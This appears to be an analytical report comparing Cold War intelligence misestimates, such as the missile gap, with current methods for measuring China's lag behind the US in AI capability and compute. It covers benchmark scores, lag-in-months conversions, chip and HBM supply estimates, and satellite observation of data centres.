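In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, two months later. American officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs by the middle of 1963, while the CIA expected 400 and the Army and Navy 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

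*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, describes how little evidence supported US estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Analysts also saw the Soviet Union repeatedly testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. In spring 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

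The analysts calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they found no trace of such an effort. Spy planes had not covered much of the country, which might explain the missing launch sites but not the missing workforce. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was overlooking the evidence. Its budget depended partly on the answer, and Parkinson and Potter remark that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services.

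Better evidence arrived within about a year. A satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer, photographs showed two ICBM complexes under construction. The table compares successive estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers that American analysts established later in the decade.

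| Launchers in | Main estimate, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Main estimate, June 1961 | Main estimate, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (that September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | none given | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Belfield, relying on a memoir by the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, wrongly writes that the June 1961 estimate had found exactly four missiles (see the table). The true figure was below even the September range, though the September forecast for 1963 was right. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reproduces the September text, explains the earlier mistake. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for a better missile.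 The tests were real but poor evidence of what Moscow meant to deploy. The Air Force still disagreed and put the 1963 force at about 250 missiles.

American procurement did not fall when estimates of the Soviet missile force did. Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, and in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* he recalled needing only three or four weeks to discover that the missile gap was in America's favour. He said his view matched the CIA's, although the agency had forecast 150 Soviet ICBMs for that summer. He then settled on 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 ICBMs would be enough, while the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minutemen. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

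Part of the reason was political, since many members of Congress wanted a large force and did not know that the gap was a myth. McNamara said in the speech that planners also had to prepare for the "worst plausible case", and although the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961, it had the means to build many more. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. If so, an accurate count of existing Soviet missiles would not have been enough, because he was buying against those the Soviet Union might build later.

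Officials could eventually cite diminishing returns as a reason to slow down. In his 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, the budget director Kermit Gordon reported a growing recognition that further additions to strategic forces served no useful purpose. An attached table estimated that raising the Minuteman force from 950 to 1,400 missiles would increase Soviet deaths in an American attack from 158 million to 165 million.

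By then the Soviet build-up was under way. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) found no evidence that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers. A later estimate in State Department records gave 205 to 235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 by fiscal year 1968, more than the official forecast of 514 to 582. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs around the end of the decade. American missiles probably gave Moscow one reason to build, as a security dilemma would predict, but the counts alone cannot distinguish a response to them from plans Moscow already had.

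Belfield thinks fear of the missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. This is doubtful for development, because his own timeline shows the United States testing an ICBM in June 1957, before the Soviet success. The fear better explains the size of the American force than its existence.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest precedent for a state computing plan that influenced rivals is Japan's "fifth generation" computer project. Japan's trade ministry presented the ten-year plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, so other countries could learn about it without spying. Work started in 1982. The machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and would eventually understand ordinary language. Japanese companies had already taken much of the memory-chip market from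 American ones, and people in Washington and London feared that the same would happen in computing and AI.

| Programme | Approximate budget | Aims | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, from 1982 | Over $400 million of public money in ten years | Parallel computers for logical reasoning | Working prototypes, almost no commercial use |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, from 1983 | $1 billion in ten years | A driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle-management system | Progress in parallel computing and some useful military software, but not the general machine intelligence it sought |
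| Alvey programme, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million in five years, £200 million of it public | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human–computer interfaces | Closer work between companies and universities, but no recovery for British computer makers |
| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase from 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU in five years, half of it public | Microelectronics, software, and office and factory computing | Cross-border research and shared standards, while European companies still trailed |

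Britain's response is the easiest to trace, because it sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference and the government then set up the committee under John Alvey that proposed the programme. The American case is less clear, because the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran Strategic Computing, had funded AI since the 1960s and had its own military uses for it. Japan's plan helped to win money from Congress, so it probably affected the scale and timing of the research more than the choice to do it. ESPRIT was also a response to American companies, above all IBM.

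Rivals knew that Japan was building specialised machines but overestimated how much it would gain from them. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the specialised machines lost their advantage, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free. An observer with complete data on the project's spending and hardware could still have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the uncertainty was about whether the technical approach would work.

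### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The Soviets did not trust the American renunciation and had no way to inspect every American laboratory.

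The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history, which worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the 1970s. Belfield attributes the programme at least partly to the false belief about the United States, but he gives the case only a paragraph, and the programme also had powerful backers at home who would have wanted it anyway.

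Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

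### Two opposite errors

American officials overestimated Germany's atomic bomb programme and the Soviet missile programme, but missed the Soviet biological weapons programme. They also underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb programme, which they expected to take about a decade. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

A rule that guards against missing a rival's programme tends to make overestimating one more likely, and the reverse is also true. Groves assumed Germany was building a bomb until someone could disprove it, so he was unlikely to overlook a German programme but likely to race against one that didn't exist. An analyst in 1960 who saw no missile sites and concluded that the Soviet Union had few missiles would have been right, but the same reasoning would have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme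 in 1975.

Failing to find a programme is informative only if the search would probably have detected a real one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has a programme, and its searches never produce false alarms. If it would detect a real programme 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If it would detect one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Searches are more likely to detect a programme to build hundreds of missiles, which requires many workers, than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look much like a vaccine plant.

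These cases don't show which error is more common. When a reader objected that Belfield had concentrated on examples that supported his view, Belfield agreed that they were cautionary tales and did not establish a pattern. He also argued that secrecy kept the missile-gap myth alive, which is partly true, but the build-up continued even after the columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding of the September 1961 estimate, four days after the estimate's date.

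Large programmes tend to gain reasons to continue beyond their original purpose. The Manhattan Project was given a new target, the Minuteman force had support in Congress, and a whole industry had grown around Soviet biological weapons. Belfield suggests that stopping such an effort is probably harder than never starting it. But Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme while the Soviet one was still running, and Alvey ended roughly on schedule.

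### Missiles and AI models

Belfield's essay warns that AI researchers might one day support an American sprint to AGI because they wrongly believe China has begun one. He wanted them to be highly confident that a rival was sprinting before they backed a sprint of their own. This places the burden of proof on those who want to race, whereas Groves placed it on those who wanted to stop. The advocates who called for an AI "Manhattan Project" in 2024 used the same history to argue for a sprint.

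The missile gap fits the Chinese case better than the German bomb, which is now a poor match because there is no doubt that China is building. Chinese developers release strong models that outsiders can test. The Soviet Union also had a real missile programme, and the Americans were wrong about its size and pace. With AI, the equivalent mistake would be to misjudge how much compute China is adding, what it wants to achieve or whether it would slow down if others did.

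The largest difference between AI and missiles is commercial demand. Only the government buys ICBMs, and it can cancel the order if it learns that the threat does not exist. American AI companies would keep their customers even if the US government learned that China had stopped building, so an AI buildup may continue after a mistaken estimate is corrected even more easily than the missile buildup did. A country would also give up more by limiting AI than by limiting missiles, because people use the same AI systems every day to write software, run call centres and help doctors.

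AI capacity is also harder to count than missiles. Once satellites could photograph launch pads, analysts could put a fairly tight limit on the number of missiles ready to fire. A photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing, so AI is closer to biological weapons in this respect. However, analysts today can try a rival's public models, and their predecessors in 1960 had no such access to a rival's products.

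A leader's effort may also help its rival more directly, because followers can openly get from distillation and open-weight models the kind of knowledge the Soviet Union needed spies to get. In 1963, officials could point to a table showing that hundreds more missiles would achieve almost nothing. Nobody has an equivalent table for AI, so a government that prepares for the worst plausible case has no obvious point at which to stop building.

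## Tests that compare Chinese and American models

Several of China's leading developers release open-weight models, which outsiders can test directly. Evaluators run these models and American ones on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking the answers. To compare the countries, they combine each model's scores into one number, take the best Chinese model as China's level, and find when an American model first reached that level. They count the months between the two releases as China's lag. The choices made at each step can change the result by months.

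### The main comparisons

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved on each of nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Field | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
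| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | Public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
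| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

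p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point rise in capability multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro's performance was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI found a smaller delay two months later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, only four months before GLM-5.2.

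The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result for cyber tasks alone, estimating that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind American models. The estimate reflects both short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, and long simulated attacks, on which it matched only the older Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The estimate also covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months.

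People can easily turn such cyber results into claims about AI in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* seems to have mistaken this for a six-to-seven-month gap in overall intelligence.

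Epoch AI's comparison, which covers the longest period, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate appears to include only models released by December 2025, so it leaves out the latest Chinese ones.

The research company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which combined ten evaluations as of April 2026. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 entered the index in fourth place, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher, and a comparable Western model had come out about four months before GLM-5.2.

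In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record.

### Kimi K3

In late 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the best Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Its successor, released on 16 July 2026, came much closer on some measures. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. NDTV reported that within hours of its release the model became the first from China to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. It also reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index.

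The British and American institutes tested K3 together, but only on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

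In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

The institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the two tests agree and show that a model near the top of a general ranking can be far behind in a field that matters to armed forces and spies.

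### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

That conversion assumes steady progress, but scores jump when new models are released. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points but an average delay of only four months. It compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Jumps can explain why the gap looks larger in points than in months. If the leader gained 8 points in one release four months ago, a follower that has just passed the leader's old level is nearly 8 points behind the newer model but only four months behind it.

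The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure how long a follower model lags behind the frontier. An analyst can count the lag from the last frontier model that scored below the follower, from the first that scored above it, or from the date when a smooth trend line crossed the follower's score. The table applies all three methods to Epoch AI's scores.

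| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Months since last US record below it | Months by trend line | Months since first US record above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 was one or four months behind, depending on the method. Scaling01 prefers the trend line, which is sensible because it depends less on when any one model came out. But the scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the trend line means a delay of three to seven months.

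The V4 Pro figures support CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for that model. They don't show that China as a whole was eight months behind, because Epoch AI gave slightly higher scores to two other Chinese models from the same month, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The differences are within the margin of error, but a country's estimated lag can depend on which model the evaluator picks to represent it.

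### How a gap can be 2.7% and several months

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale's zero is set. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 37% lower than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale but 6% lower on Epoch AI's. Neither scale has a natural zero, so neither percentage measures how much less V4 Pro can do.

A small percentage gap in ECI scores can represent months of progress. The best score was about 162 in the summer of 2026, and a year of frontier progress adds 14 points, less than 9% of that score. Kimi K3 was 3.2% behind Claude Fable 5, which is more than four months at that pace.

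The previous edition of Stanford's index took its figure from Arena, where the best models' ratings are now around 1,500. If the 2.7% also comes from Arena, it is a gap of about 40 points. Under the usual rating formula, users would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. Two models can be that close in users' votes even if only one can carry out a long cyberattack, because most users never ask for anything so hard.

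Easy tasks also make the gap between models look smaller. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead on CAISI's scale means its odds of success are about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by less than three points.

### Errors that favour the follower or the leader

When models score near a test's maximum, the follower looks closer to the leader than it is, because the leader's score can't rise much further. All three mathematics tests in CAISI's table have this problem. Tests that are too hard can make the follower look worse than it is. K3 would have scored zero for full control on ExploitBench whether it had just missed or had never come close, although the benchmark's marks for partial progress help to separate the two. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn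 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one fixed set of questions to compare models from different periods, because no set stays at the right difficulty for long.

A model can score higher on questions it saw in training without being more capable. American models can benefit from this too, so it makes the gap look smaller only if Chinese models benefit more. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found signs that they do. According to Hindustan Times, his analysis found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the tests, perhaps without realising it.

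CAISI's two software tests show a similar pattern. V4 Pro scored 7 points below GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points below it on the private one, PortBench. But Claude Opus 4.6, an American model, was also much further behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, trailing by 18 points instead of 2. Part of V4 Pro's larger gap is therefore probably because PortBench separates strong models better, rather than because of leaked questions.

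Comparing only released models favours the side that holds its models back for less time. Suppose American companies wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one. A measured delay of seven months would then mean a true delay of nine. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview to only about forty partners, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*. CAISI's comparison that month covered only publicly released models, which excluded Mythos Preview. Thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* points out that the case for a delay of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 requires ignoring models of that class and counting from public release. Chinese companies also have internal models, and outsiders know even less about how long they hold them back.

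The measured gap between Chinese and American models is smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just before one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so some of that 18-point gap comes from the new method.

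Scores also depend on the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and on the budget for each attempt. CAISI gave all models the same basic scaffold and the same limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But a token of GPT-5.5's output costs nearly nine times as much as one of V4 Pro's, so equal token limits favour GPT-5.5 if the aim is to compare what the models can do with the same spending.

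Small changes in the set-up also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a special prompt from the model's developer, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. In that assessment and the K3 tests, the evaluators also switched off the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests to American models. This raises the American scores above what an ordinary customer would get, but it is the right choice for a government that wants to know what the models can do.

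Evaluators may also have a stake in the result. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro only three to six months behind, and Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI has the opposite interest, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one.

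As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one test. Epoch AI's similar figure for V4 Pro is more reassuring, because Epoch AI is not a government agency. PortBench's results still have to be taken on trust, because its questions are kept secret to keep them out of training data and outsiders can't check them.

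Most of these errors make the follower look closer than it is, and they are probably larger for public tests and developers' own figures. The follower's lag in months on private tests is therefore a better guide than percentages on public ones, though private tests are few and cover a narrow range of work.

### Investment and future models

A test of a released model is evidence of what its developer could do some months earlier, with the chips and staff it had then, but not of what the developer is spending now. If a Chinese company stopped training new models today, it could still release finished ones for months, and its scores would keep rising.

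After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, no Chinese model on Epoch AI's list beat its score for four months. DeepSeek then beat it with an update in May, and several Chinese companies passed it later that year. An American official would therefore have been wrong to take the four-month gap as a halt in Chinese progress.

Tests are no better at predicting what a rival will have in two years. After GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the June 2026 frontier by early 2027. That would leave China more than half a year behind, as it had been on average since 2023, although the prediction sounded like a forecast of China catching up.

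Even a few months ahead, forecasts of the leading models' scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's projection for a new frontier model on 1 January 2027, based on data up to 1 September 2026, has a 90% interval of 166 to 176 points, a range equal to more than eight months of progress. A two-year forecast for China would also have to account for its future chip supply and how much its developers still learn from American models.

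## Counting chips and data centres, and detecting a halt

Outsiders estimate a country's compute by counting the AI chips it makes and legally imports, then adding estimates of smuggled chips and of capacity its companies rent abroad. They should also subtract chips that have failed or sit unused. Finally, they convert the total into a common unit, because a million weak chips can do less work than a few hundred thousand strong ones.

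### Adding up China's chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, works through most of these steps. It measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
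| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, press investigations, simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, press reports, simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The low end of the range for the total is roughly the sum of the four low estimates, and the high end is roughly the sum of the four high estimates. That would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were unrelated, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

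The row for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers, mainly Nvidia, are public companies that report their sales. But the H100e unit does not account for memory speed. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules, and these count as only 224,000 H100e. Yet the H20 moves data in and out of memory so quickly that, according to ChinaTalk, it arguably beats the H100 at serving users.

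Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e that indictments and press reports allege were diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduces this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips, with a range from 10% to 80%. Before any discount, 300,000 detected H100e would imply a total of 375,000 at the highest detection rate and 3 million at the lowest. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000, but both use some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

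Rented capacity is even harder to count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would disclose it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* cautions that delivered chips can take time to install and switch on. A count of sales therefore overstates working compute. If 5% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China had failed and 10% of the rest were still in storage, about 1.54 million would be working.

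Two cross-checks give similar totals. ChinaTalk's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the compute that China's AI industry needs, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its writer had not seen the other figure, but he acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader then pointed to a Chinese government speech that claimed 1.59 million petaFLOPS (10^15 FLOP per second each) of AI compute at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted at the precision common in training, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but half as many if they counted 8-bit operations.

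### Huawei's output and the memory it needs

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Shipments alone are a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can make without foreign parts. According to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and was heading for 805,000 in 2025, but was drawing on a stockpile of 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan.

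A better method is to count the scarcest input. Processor manufacturing stopped being the obvious bottleneck in 2025, when SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei's Ascend processors would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, while SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, would have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year. The shortage is now in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy.

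Epoch AI therefore built its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available:

| Memory | Ascend chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million |

These chips amount to about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share reaches 6%. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

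That forecast depends heavily on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, though South Korean suppliers began shipping this type of memory in 2022. But TrendForce reports that CXMT has begun small-scale production of the next type and plans a large expansion in 2027. Epoch AI already expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so Huawei would start to be limited less by memory and more by its weaker processors.

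### Why published ratios differ

Estimates of China's total compute had grown by the autumn of 2026. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million H100e and projected 8.8 million for 2027. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented compute was about 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total near 6 million. Part of the rise since April reflects new capacity, as Malaysian and Indonesian sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Another part may come from ChinaTalk's new estimation model.

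Estimates of US capacity depend on whether an analyst counts chips by location or by owner. By Epoch AI's count, leading chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips worldwide by the end of 2025. If 72% of that capacity was in the United States, as Epoch AI's later figure for all compute since 2022 suggests, the country had about 14 million H100 equivalents. American cloud companies owned about 16 million, some of them abroad. Neither figure is exact, since Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million. Both are also out of date, because Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than everything sold before it.

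Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 7 to 1 to 100 to 1. The lowest ratio comes from Epoch AI's shares of compute by location, 72% for the United States and 10% for China. The Institute for Progress estimates 16 to 1, but ChinaTalk explains that this figure compares the leading developers of each country, including the compute that the Chinese ones rent abroad. ServerNews reported the same ratio as a comparison of the two countries as a whole. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He was speaking at a conference and gave no count.

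Ratios of annual production are larger. Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, and the Institute for Progress put China's production at 1–2% of America's in 2026, a ratio of between 50 and 100 to 1. These figures are more useful for judging what would happen if foreign supplies stopped than for judging what China can use now, because Chinese-made chips were only about a third of China's compute in April.

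Mismatched dates can also distort a ratio. Dividing the American 14 million of December 2025 by the Chinese 4.6 million of October 2026 gives 3 to 1, which understates the American lead because it leaves out about ten months of American purchases. These purchases matter, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The ratio between leading developers is probably the most relevant for a government worried about frontier models, while national totals matter more for how widely a country can use AI.

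### From chips to a training run

An estimate of chips becomes an estimate of a training run once the analyst adds a running time and a utilisation rate, meaning the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100-class chips at 10^15 FLOP per second each, with 40% utilisation, for 100 days of 86,400 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

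The next table changes the number of chips and the utilisation but keeps the 100 days. Totals are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Chips | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 150,000 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

An outsider whose chip count could be off by half and whose utilisation estimate could be off by ten percentage points is left with a fivefold range of estimates. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double every number in the table, since an H100 works about twice as fast at that precision. For Chinese chips, the numbers are probably too high. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so they probably achieve less of their peak speed than Nvidia's chips do.

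Even an exact FLOP total would not determine how capable the model is. If a better algorithm halved the compute needed for a given level of capability, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP would achieve what had taken 3.5 × 10^26, and the data centre would look the same from outside.

### What outsiders can see of a data centre

Chips give off heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing it can hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this to follow a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, where workers began clearing land in October 2023. In June 2025, satellite images showed coloured smears on some of the first building's cooling fans. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so the smears meant the fans were turning. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw what looked like water vapour above that building but none above a second one, which still had a crane over it. It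 did not yet count the second building. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts for their chips and an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents.

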